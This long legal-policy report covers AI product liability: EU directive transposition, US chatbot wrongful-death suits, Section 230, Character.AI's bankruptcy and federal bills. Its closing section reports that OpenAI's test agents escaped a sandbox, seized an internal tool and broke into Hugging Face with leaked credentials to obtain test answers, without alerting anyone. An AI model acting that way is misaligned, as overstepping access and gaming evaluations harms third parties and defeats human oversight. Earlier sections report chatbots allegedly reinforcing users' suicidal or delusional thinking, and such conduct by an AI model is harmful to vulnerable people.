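Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted only three member states that had written the directive into national law. Hungary's parliament did so in December 2025, Lithuania's in June 2026, and Croatia in July. Twelve others had prepared draft laws and seven had taken earlier steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

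Germany then became the fourth. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. The Netherlands and Slovakia were also well advanced in the summer. Austria was late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament for consultation on 23 October, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December.

The delay matters because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a country puts it into national law. A patient injured in a country that missed the deadline could ask the court to interpret existing law as far as possible in line with the directive, or might seek compensation from the state.

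Even in countries that are ready, the new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old directive still covered products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

Models already on the European market therefore start under the 1985 rules, which leave it unclear whether software is a product. Many will soon come under the new rules, because under recital 40 a substantial modification through an update or continuous learning counts as making the product available again at the time of the change. A major upgrade to an older model in 2027 could have this effect, but a small correction would not.

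It is also unclear when a developer places a hosted model on the market. A company could argue that it did so once, when the model first became available in the EU. A customer who subscribed in 2027 could reply that each customer receives a separate product. The law firm Wolf Theiss expects court decisions to take some time because the rules apply only to new products (*EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026).

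## Chatbot lawsuits, 2024–2026

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the makers of the chatbot app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States. Other families then sued OpenAI, as did relatives of people whom ChatGPT users had allegedly killed. Most of these cases concern a single death. American courts began to work out through them how ordinary negligence and product liability rules apply to chatbot developers.

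### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including celebrities and fictional heroes. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. Her order set out Garcia's allegations, which she had to treat as true because the defendants had asked her to dismiss the case. No court has tested the allegations since.

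Garcia's account begins at Google, where the engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees also warned that people might read too much meaning into the model's words. The two men left that November to found Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI about a year later. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

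Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and exchanged romantic and sexual messages with some of them. He also talked to a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within months he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A human therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app. Sewell died in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

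Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and several other wrongs. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress on Garcia herself. In Florida such a claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and the alleged conduct was aimed at her son.

### The rulings on product, duty and speech

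The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway accepted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products. But Garcia had also complained about the app's design, alleging that it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

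That line is easy to draw for a missing age check but much harder to draw for a language model's behaviour. If a company trains a model to agree with its users, that tendency is a design choice, but it harms people only through what the model writes. Conway did not have to resolve this problem, because Garcia alleged that the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

The defendants argued against the negligence claim that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Florida law usually imposes that duty only on someone with custody or control of the person, such as a hospital, and Conway agreed that this did not apply to the defendants. She relied instead on a general rule that a duty arises when an activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant can control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers when they released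 the app, which was enough for Conway to conclude that the release created a duty. She did not decide whether the release was careless.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because Character.AI's output was speech that its users had a right to receive. Conway let them invoke their users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a social media company leaves its decisions about content to an AI system.

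The free-speech group FIRE, on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway was wrong. Their objection has some merit, because Conway accepted that listeners have rights of their own, and a reader can learn from a text no matter who or what wrote it. But even a ruling that chatbot output is speech would not necessarily protect developers from claims about age checks or other features that have little to do with the content.

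### Google's role and the settlement

Google had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, but Conway let two claims against the company proceed. One treated Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the underlying model had begun at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and computing power without which the app could not have existed. An allegation that Character Technologies merely used technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough.

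The other claim was that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Google's internal reports on LaMDA's dangers could show knowledge. As for help, the Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that Twitter did not aid the Islamic State merely by letting it use a service open to everyone. Conway distinguished that case because Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies. Under her reasoning, someone harmed by a small company's product built on a frontier developer's model might be able to sue the richer developer too.

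She also gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders. Garcia had alleged that they set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and that the 2024 deal left it a shell.

Garcia's case settled before reaching a jury. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed a settlement between Garcia and Character Technologies, both its founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The documents did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)).

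A settlement sets no precedent, and Conway's order sets very little. It is one trial judge's ruling on untested allegations, and other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. FIRE points out that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the settlement then left nothing to appeal. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, an early commentary on the order on Eric Goldman's blog, suggested that such victories might give plaintiffs "false hope", and also that a flood of lawsuits might extinguish the AI industry.

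### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines alleged that OpenAI used technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

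This allegation is strong under the Hand formula, because a company can probably extend a precaution it already uses with little added burden. OpenAI could answer that recognising a person in danger is harder than recognising a request for song lyrics, and that abruptly ending the conversation might make things worse. On the day the lawsuit was filed, the company published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve.

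In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also blamed misuse, citing terms that required minors to have a parent's consent and forbade users to bypass its safety measures.

The argument about causation depends on whether Adam would have died without ChatGPT, and the answer would depend on his medical history and the full record of his conversations. The argument about misuse is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable. OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, and a safeguard for people in crisis has to allow for attempts to get around it. A developer would make similar arguments after a catastrophic attack, since its terms of use would almost certainly have forbidden the attack.

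### The cases that followed

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. In one, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blamed ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o for their son's mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers asked the California courts to manage the seven cases together with the Raines'.

In their request, the lawyers alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed because it stored intimate details about its users, imitated human empathy, affirmed whatever users felt, encouraged them to keep talking and was available at any hour. They also alleged inadequate testing and a failure to warn. Their focus on design made the claims safer under the distinction Conway had drawn. They relied on ordinary tort law rather than on SB 243, California's new companion chatbot law.

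According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of these eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, the users survived and sued for harm to themselves. Four of the eight include a claim that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a statute. The lawyers' request cites California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and assisting a suicide, neither of which was written with software in mind.

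Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and brought twelve cases together in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. Coordination lets one judge decide the shared legal questions and lets the lawyers share documents and expert witnesses, but each family still has to prove what caused its own loss. Murphy paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a trial judge took over, so he did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI careless. No verdict in any of the twelve cases had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

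In October, Tech Justice Law, a group that represents many of the families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Their claim is based on dangerous medical advice, a more familiar kind of wrong.

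On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resembled those Meta had settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). A state suing under such laws generally does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases, but any penalties normally go to the state rather than the families.

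### Section 230

Internet companies often defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law under which an online service provider is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network. The protection does not cover material that the company helped to create, even in part.

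A chatbot composes its own replies, so the natural reading is that its developer gets no protection for them. The developer could respond that the model only recombines other people's writing in answer to a user's request. This is more plausible when the chatbot reproduces a web page than when it advises a user on a personal crisis. Character.AI is a slightly harder case because users design some of the characters. Garcia alleged that even these characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data.

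Claimants can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a company's own design. In 2021 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed. The parents said the feature had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously, and they did not seek to hold Snap responsible for anyone's message.

None of this settles whether Section 230 applies to AI. Conway's order does not mention the law, and the defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on the First Amendment. OpenAI raised Section 230 as one of its defences in *Raine*. In a nonbinding remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that generates new text goes beyond what Section 230 protects.

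If courts applied Section 230 to a chatbot's replies, a developer might owe nothing for instructions that helped a terrorist, however careless its safeguards were. Section 230 would fit much less well as a defence for a developer whose agent broke into a computer by itself, because the victim would be suing over an intrusion rather than a publication.

### When a user harms someone else

Two sets of allegations come closer to catastrophic misuse because they involve the death of someone other than the chatbot's user. One of the twelve coordinated cases, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) names it among the group's most prominent cases. The bank, which represents Adams's estate, alleges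 that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusion that his mother was spying on him.

The other allegations concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, claiming ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

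In the Adams case, the alleged defect is that ChatGPT made a disturbed man more dangerous. A lawyer can argue this in much the same way as the suicide cases, though the victim is different. The widow alleges that a man who meant to kill used ChatGPT as a tool. Someone who asked a model for help with a biological weapon would also be using it as a tool, so a ruling on her claim would be more relevant to catastrophic misuse than a ruling on *Raine*.

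A claim that OpenAI should have warned of a user's planned crime is also harder to win, because American law seldom requires anyone to warn of another person's crimes. California has made an exception for therapists since 1976, when its supreme court held that they must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI is not a therapist, and a user may never name a victim. But unlike most toolmakers, it has a record of what its customers say they intend to do. Holding OpenAI liable only for threats it knew about could discourage it from monitoring conversations, but a court could avoid this by asking what a reasonable developer would have noticed.

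Older cases about violent entertainment favour OpenAI. After a school shooting in Kentucky, the victims' parents sued companies whose games, films and websites had allegedly influenced the killer. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that the ideas in this material were not products and that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the attack. A claimant against OpenAI would reply that a chatbot answers one person's questions about one plan, unlike a film, which is the same for every viewer.

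In 1997, however, another federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, despite the First Amendment. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. No frontier developer would concede that, and most train their models to refuse such requests, so victims of AI misuse would need a court to go further than the 1997 ruling.

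A claim of aiding and abetting faces a similar obstacle. Conway could distinguish the Twitter case because Google had provided special services to a single company. A gunman who uses ChatGPT as any member of the public can looks closer to the Islamic State's members on Twitter, although ChatGPT does write a separate answer for each user. Negligence is more promising because it does not require actual knowledge. The Florida rule that Conway applied protects "others" who face a foreseeable risk, and its wording does not limit it to customers. The widow would still have to show that the gunman's decision to kill did not break the chain of causation.

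### Applying the rulings to an attack on the power grid

The grid operator in the earlier example, which lost $600 million of equipment in an attack, could rely on Conway's order to argue that the model's safeguards were part of a product and that their design was defective. Its case would be weaker if it argued that the commands themselves were the defect, because those look like the "ideas or expressions" that Conway excluded.

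The reasoning on duty would also help the operator, because developers have acknowledged the risk of misuse and can control a model that runs on their own servers. The developer of an open-weight model would argue that it no longer controlled the model by the time of the attack, and the operator would answer that the developer chose to publish the weights.

Access to documents might be the most useful. Once a claim survives a motion to dismiss, the claimant can normally demand relevant internal records, and the same rules apply to a suicide and an attack on the grid. Garcia relied on research by Google's own employees to argue that the company knew of the dangers. The grid operator would look for test results that showed a weakness in the safeguards and for messages about whether to fix it. The public might never see these records, since courts often keep commercial secrets confidential and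 a settlement ends the search.

The suicide cases offer much less help with causation. In *Raine*, the parties dispute how a conversation affected one vulnerable person, and both sides can read that conversation. After an attack on the grid, the criminal might have hidden or deleted the evidence of what the model contributed. However, a court could decide once, for all the victims of a single attack, whether the model had made it possible, whereas each family in the coordinated cases has to prove causation separately.

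A settlement with five families also does not show that a developer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. At Weil's figure of $10 million per life, OpenAI's reported insurance would pay for 30 deaths.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies ran out of money without causing a disaster on that scale. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. In its court papers, the company blamed high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and regulators' attention.

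The costs seem to have mattered most. Bot Mutiny, citing 404 Media's report on the chief executive's statement to the court, writes that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was still losing $8–9 million a month in August. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

Under American bankruptcy law, the filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company itself. Lenders with security over its assets are paid first, and injured people usually share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. A buyer can often acquire the business free of old claims. Families who settled in January would also have to seek any money the company still owed them through the bankruptcy, but the terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it owed them anything.

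Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owes more than $50 million and plans an auction starting with a $20 million bid from Disney. (Bot Mutiny, again citing 404 Media, describes the $20 million as an offer for a licence.) If $20 million were all the company had, and every creditor ranked equally, they would receive at most 40 cents for each dollar owed. Another $50 million of injury claims would reduce that to 20 cents, so a family with a $10 million judgment would get at most $2 million before deducting bankruptcy costs, though insurance might add to that.

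Claimants could still pursue Google, because the pause does not normally protect other defendants. Conway's rulings on Google therefore matter more than they seemed to in 2025, when Character Technologies was still a going concern. But a claimant would have to prove that Google had contributed a defective component or knowingly helped, which is harder than proving a case against the company that ran the app. Proving the founders personally liable would be harder still.

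The bankruptcy also shows why timing matters when a law requires a developer to prove that it can pay. A check in 2023 would have found a company worth $1 billion, but a family whose child was harmed that year might not have obtained a judgment until the money was gone. Compulsory insurance would have helped if the policy covered harm that occurred before the company failed.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court on 14 October that any sale of the business or its data must address child safety, age checks and privacy. They did not formally object to a sale but reserved the right to. Such conditions could protect the app's more than 20 million monthly users under a new owner, but would not add to the money available for people the app had already harmed.

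## The contest in the US Congress up to mid-2026

Congress also responded to the deaths behind the chatbot lawsuits. On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced a bill to let people harmed by AI sue its developers in federal court. Another senator had already proposed shielding developers from some lawsuits, and the White House wanted to stop states from penalising developers for other people's crimes. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Those that would have changed liability mostly concerned ordinary injuries. The main proposal on catastrophic risk relied on safety plans and audits and left compensation to state law.

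### The AI LEAD Act

Dick Durbin of Illinois and Josh Hawley of Missouri sponsored the *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It would classify AI systems as products, which would settle a question American courts were still deciding case by case. A claimant could win by proving any one of the following:

- the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design;
- the developer failed to take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings;
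- the product did not live up to an express promise about it;
- the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used, or when misused in a foreseeable way.

The claimant would also have to show that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm. The last ground is strict liability.

A claimant in a design case would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The bill attaches this requirement to the first ground for liability, but doesn't make clear whether the requirement also limits the last. If it does, strict liability for a bad design would add little to negligence.

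The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in a system, so a developer could not argue that an unintended ability was outside the design. The definition resembles the scientists' clause on unpredictable systems, but the claimant would still have to show that the risk was foreseeable.

The bill counts financial loss and emotional distress as harm, along with injury and property damage, so it would cover losses that negligence law usually leaves out. But it is inconsistent about businesses. Its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", while the section on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General. In the earlier example of the power grid attack, a worker could try to claim lost wages, but the grid operator and the factories probably could not sue under the bill and would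 have to rely on state law.

A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If a clinic used a diagnostic model whose developer had gone bankrupt, for example, a misdiagnosed patient could recover from the clinic whatever the developer would have owed, and the clinic could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would give businesses a reason to choose developers that could pay damages. The rule would help much less in a catastrophe, because most deployers are poorer than the developers they would replace.

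The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm had already happened. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and time before a claimant turned 18 would not count. Families could therefore sue over some earlier deaths. Developers could not use their contracts to waive these rights. States could keep or pass stronger protections, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflicted.

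In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. The bill has no threshold for catastrophic harm, no cap on damages and no insurance requirement. It might not cover an accident during testing, because claimants in design and strict liability cases would have to show that the product was defective when the developer sold or distributed it.

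### Senator Blackburn's duty of care

On 18 March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. It contained product liability rules much like those in the AI LEAD Act, including strict liability and joint liability for developers and deployers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), the draft would also impose a duty of care on chatbot developers to prevent foreseeable harm. A breach would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The commission enforces that act and private citizens cannot sue under it, so victims would have to claim damages under the draft's product liability rules or state law.

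The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Developers could then no longer argue that Section 230 protects them when a chatbot gives someone instructions for a weapon, though they could still invoke the First Amendment.

For the most advanced systems, Blackburn relied on a compulsory evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. A developer that refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day. Testing could reveal a danger before anyone was hurt, but the fine would be for refusing to take part, whether or not the model later caused a disaster.

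### The RISE Act's protection for developers

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act* in June 2025. The bill would protect a developer from civil liability for an AI system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, used the system to serve a client.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's training data, tests and limitations, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals about known ways the system could fail. It could redact trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety. After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure, it would have 30 days to update these documents. If it missed the deadline and this led to harm, it would lose its protection.

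Senator Cynthia Lummis said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and left professionals responsible for their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). The bill's immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. But if a developer's careless testing missed a flaw and its model then failed to detect a tumour on a scan, the patient could not sue the developer for negligence. If the doctor had reasonably trusted the model, the patient might have no claim against anyone.

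The bill could also shield developers from liability for some disasters, because its protection depends on who used the system, not on how many people were harmed. If an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculations to design a dam and the dam collapsed, the developer could be immune from claims by anyone downstream. The bill would not protect the developer of a model that a criminal used to attack a power grid.

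### How preemption can remove a claim

The RISE Act would work by preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law almost wherever it has the power to legislate. Most American tort law is state law, and there is no general federal law of negligence to replace it. If Congress displaced state claims against AI developers without creating federal ones, victims would have no legal basis to sue, and developers would lose much of their financial reason to prevent harm.

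A provision in Congress's 2025 budget bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, warned that this would block wrongful death and product liability suits without replacing them.

The provision did exempt generally applicable laws, including those on civil liability, if they treated AI in the same way as other systems with comparable functions. The paper objected that AI usually replaces a person, so there would be no comparable system. A court might have disagreed, since negligence law applies to ordinary software too. But victims would have had to win that argument before a court considered whether the developer had been careless. The Senate removed the provision in July 2025 by 99 votes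 to 1, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

Small differences in wording can decide such disputes. In 2002 the Supreme Court let a man sue an engine maker over his wife's death, although a federal boating statute preempted any state "law or regulation" setting a different safety standard. The court read those words to mean enacted rules and noted that the statute expressly preserved common-law liability. In 2008 it held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices blocked a patient's tort claims. A savings clause, which lists the laws a statute leaves in place, can prevent much of this uncertainty.

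### The White House's approach

On 11 December 2025, President Trump revived the effort to override state AI laws with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws, and directed officials to draft a federal law to preempt state ones.

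An executive order cannot abolish state tort law by itself, so the danger for victims lay in the legislation that the order called for. This proposal was to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI, plus other topics to be decided later. The order did not mention common law, product liability or catastrophic risk. A state statute that made AI developers strictly liable would be a "State AI law", though ordinary negligence law hardly would. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* found it unclear whether the administration would support the AI LEAD Act or consider it too burdensome.

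The White House released the resulting recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 20 March. They would let states enforce "laws of general applicability", presumably including negligence law, against developers, but would not allow states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

If "penalize" covers only fines, victims could still claim damages. If it covers damages too, the grid operator might be unable to sue the developer whose model had helped the attacker. The operator would argue that it was suing over the developer's own careless safeguards, not the attacker's crime. In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Gabrielle Tran writes that the two are hard to separate when a model's design and a user's requests jointly produce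 the result. Tran expects that states would respond with narrower safety laws, such as requiring a suicide-prevention protocol, and avoid broad duties to monitor how people use a system.

Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the recommendation to the federal law that protects gun makers. That law blocks most suits over criminal misuse of guns but has exceptions, including one for makers that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing them. The White House proposed no such exception for AI.

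The White House argued that AI development crosses state lines and affects national security, so states should not regulate it. That is a good reason for a federal rule on misuse, but the framework proposed none that would compensate victims. The proposed shield would matter most in catastrophes where a person uses a model as a weapon. It would not obviously apply if an AI agent did the damage by itself, since no third party would have broken the law.

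### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would bring SB 53's safety plans and incident reports into federal law. It would also use SB 53's thresholds, which are $500 million in revenue for large developers, and more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in property damage for catastrophic risk. Licensed auditors would check the plans every six months and judge whether they were adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

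Federal and state attorneys general would enforce the draft's rules, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), so victims would still have to sue under state law. The draft would protect their right to sue more clearly than the White House's documents do. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says it would preserve common-law remedies, "including product liability claims".

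| Text | State law it would displace | State law it would spare |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; it asks for a federal law to preempt state AI laws that conflict with White House policy | Child safety, data centres, governments' own use of AI, and topics to be decided |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Unduly burdensome AI laws, rules on AI development, and penalties for third parties' crimes | Laws of general applicability, zoning, and rules on states' own use of AI |
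| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Laws that conflict with some of its provisions | "Generally applicable law, such as a body of common law" |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws on deployment and use |

The draft's protection for general laws matters as much as its protection for common law. Wrongful-death claims rest mainly on state statutes, so a clause that saved only common-law remedies might not preserve them.

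In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but opposed it as written because of the preemption clause. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, so the clause could override a chatbot law that companies could obey only by changing how they train their models. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2012, when it struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

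A reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that Bullock overlooks the word "model". Most state laws regulate products built on models, and companies can often comply by adding filters or parental controls without retraining the model. The draft also expressly exempts laws on what happens after deployment. This is a strong answer for chatbots and hiring software, but it is much less reassuring about catastrophic risk, because frontier developers train the models themselves and both sides agree that the draft would displace state frontier safety laws.

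The draft's definition of development includes "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment" whether a model is safe enough to release. For three years, a state therefore could not pass a law banning unreasonably dangerous releases, as SB 1047 would have done, or a law about accidents in testing. A jury could still find that a release or a test had been negligent, so ordinary tort law would be the main way for states to hold developers responsible for these decisions.

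A new state law imposing strict liability is a harder case. Its supporters would say that it addresses harm after deployment, while a developer would argue, using Bullock's reasoning, that its real purpose is to change how companies build models. The draft's savings clause for common-law remedies would not settle this dispute, because the law would be a statute written specifically for AI.

The safety plans could help victims prove negligence, as under SB 53, and so could the audit reports. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Victims would have one fewer company to sue, and a careless auditor would mainly risk losing its licence. Bullock also found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's precautions inadequate.

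Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that companies do all their core safety work during development, which states could no longer regulate under the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, labour and civil society groups also opposed the draft. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it within hours.

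### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The AI LEAD Act had not moved beyond introduction by late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, and no later action had been publicly reported by early December. The RISE Act was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June (PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*). It had no cosponsors, and its planned start date of 1 December 2025 had passed without a vote. Bills that Congress does not pass before the session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

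The Blackburn and Obernolte–Trahan texts began as discussion drafts, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Neither had become law. The White House framework was only a set of recommendations, and Congress had not enacted the framework's proposed shield against liability for third parties' crimes. State tort law therefore still applied when AI agents began breaking into real companies' systems in July 2026.

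## AI agents break into real systems and the lawsuits follow, 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that it ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, which drove most of the attack. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's investigation, they were trying to get the answers to the test.

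### The warnings before the attack

The agents had first escaped weeks earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) takes the dates up to 11 July from a later lawsuit, which drew heavily on reports by OpenAI and the research nonprofit METR. The software developer Simon Willison traced the two public announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents reach the internet from the sandbox |
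| 26 June | Agents take control of an internal software tool |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the tool offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 10–11 July | Agents use leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. Some of the agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", but no agent tried to alert a human.

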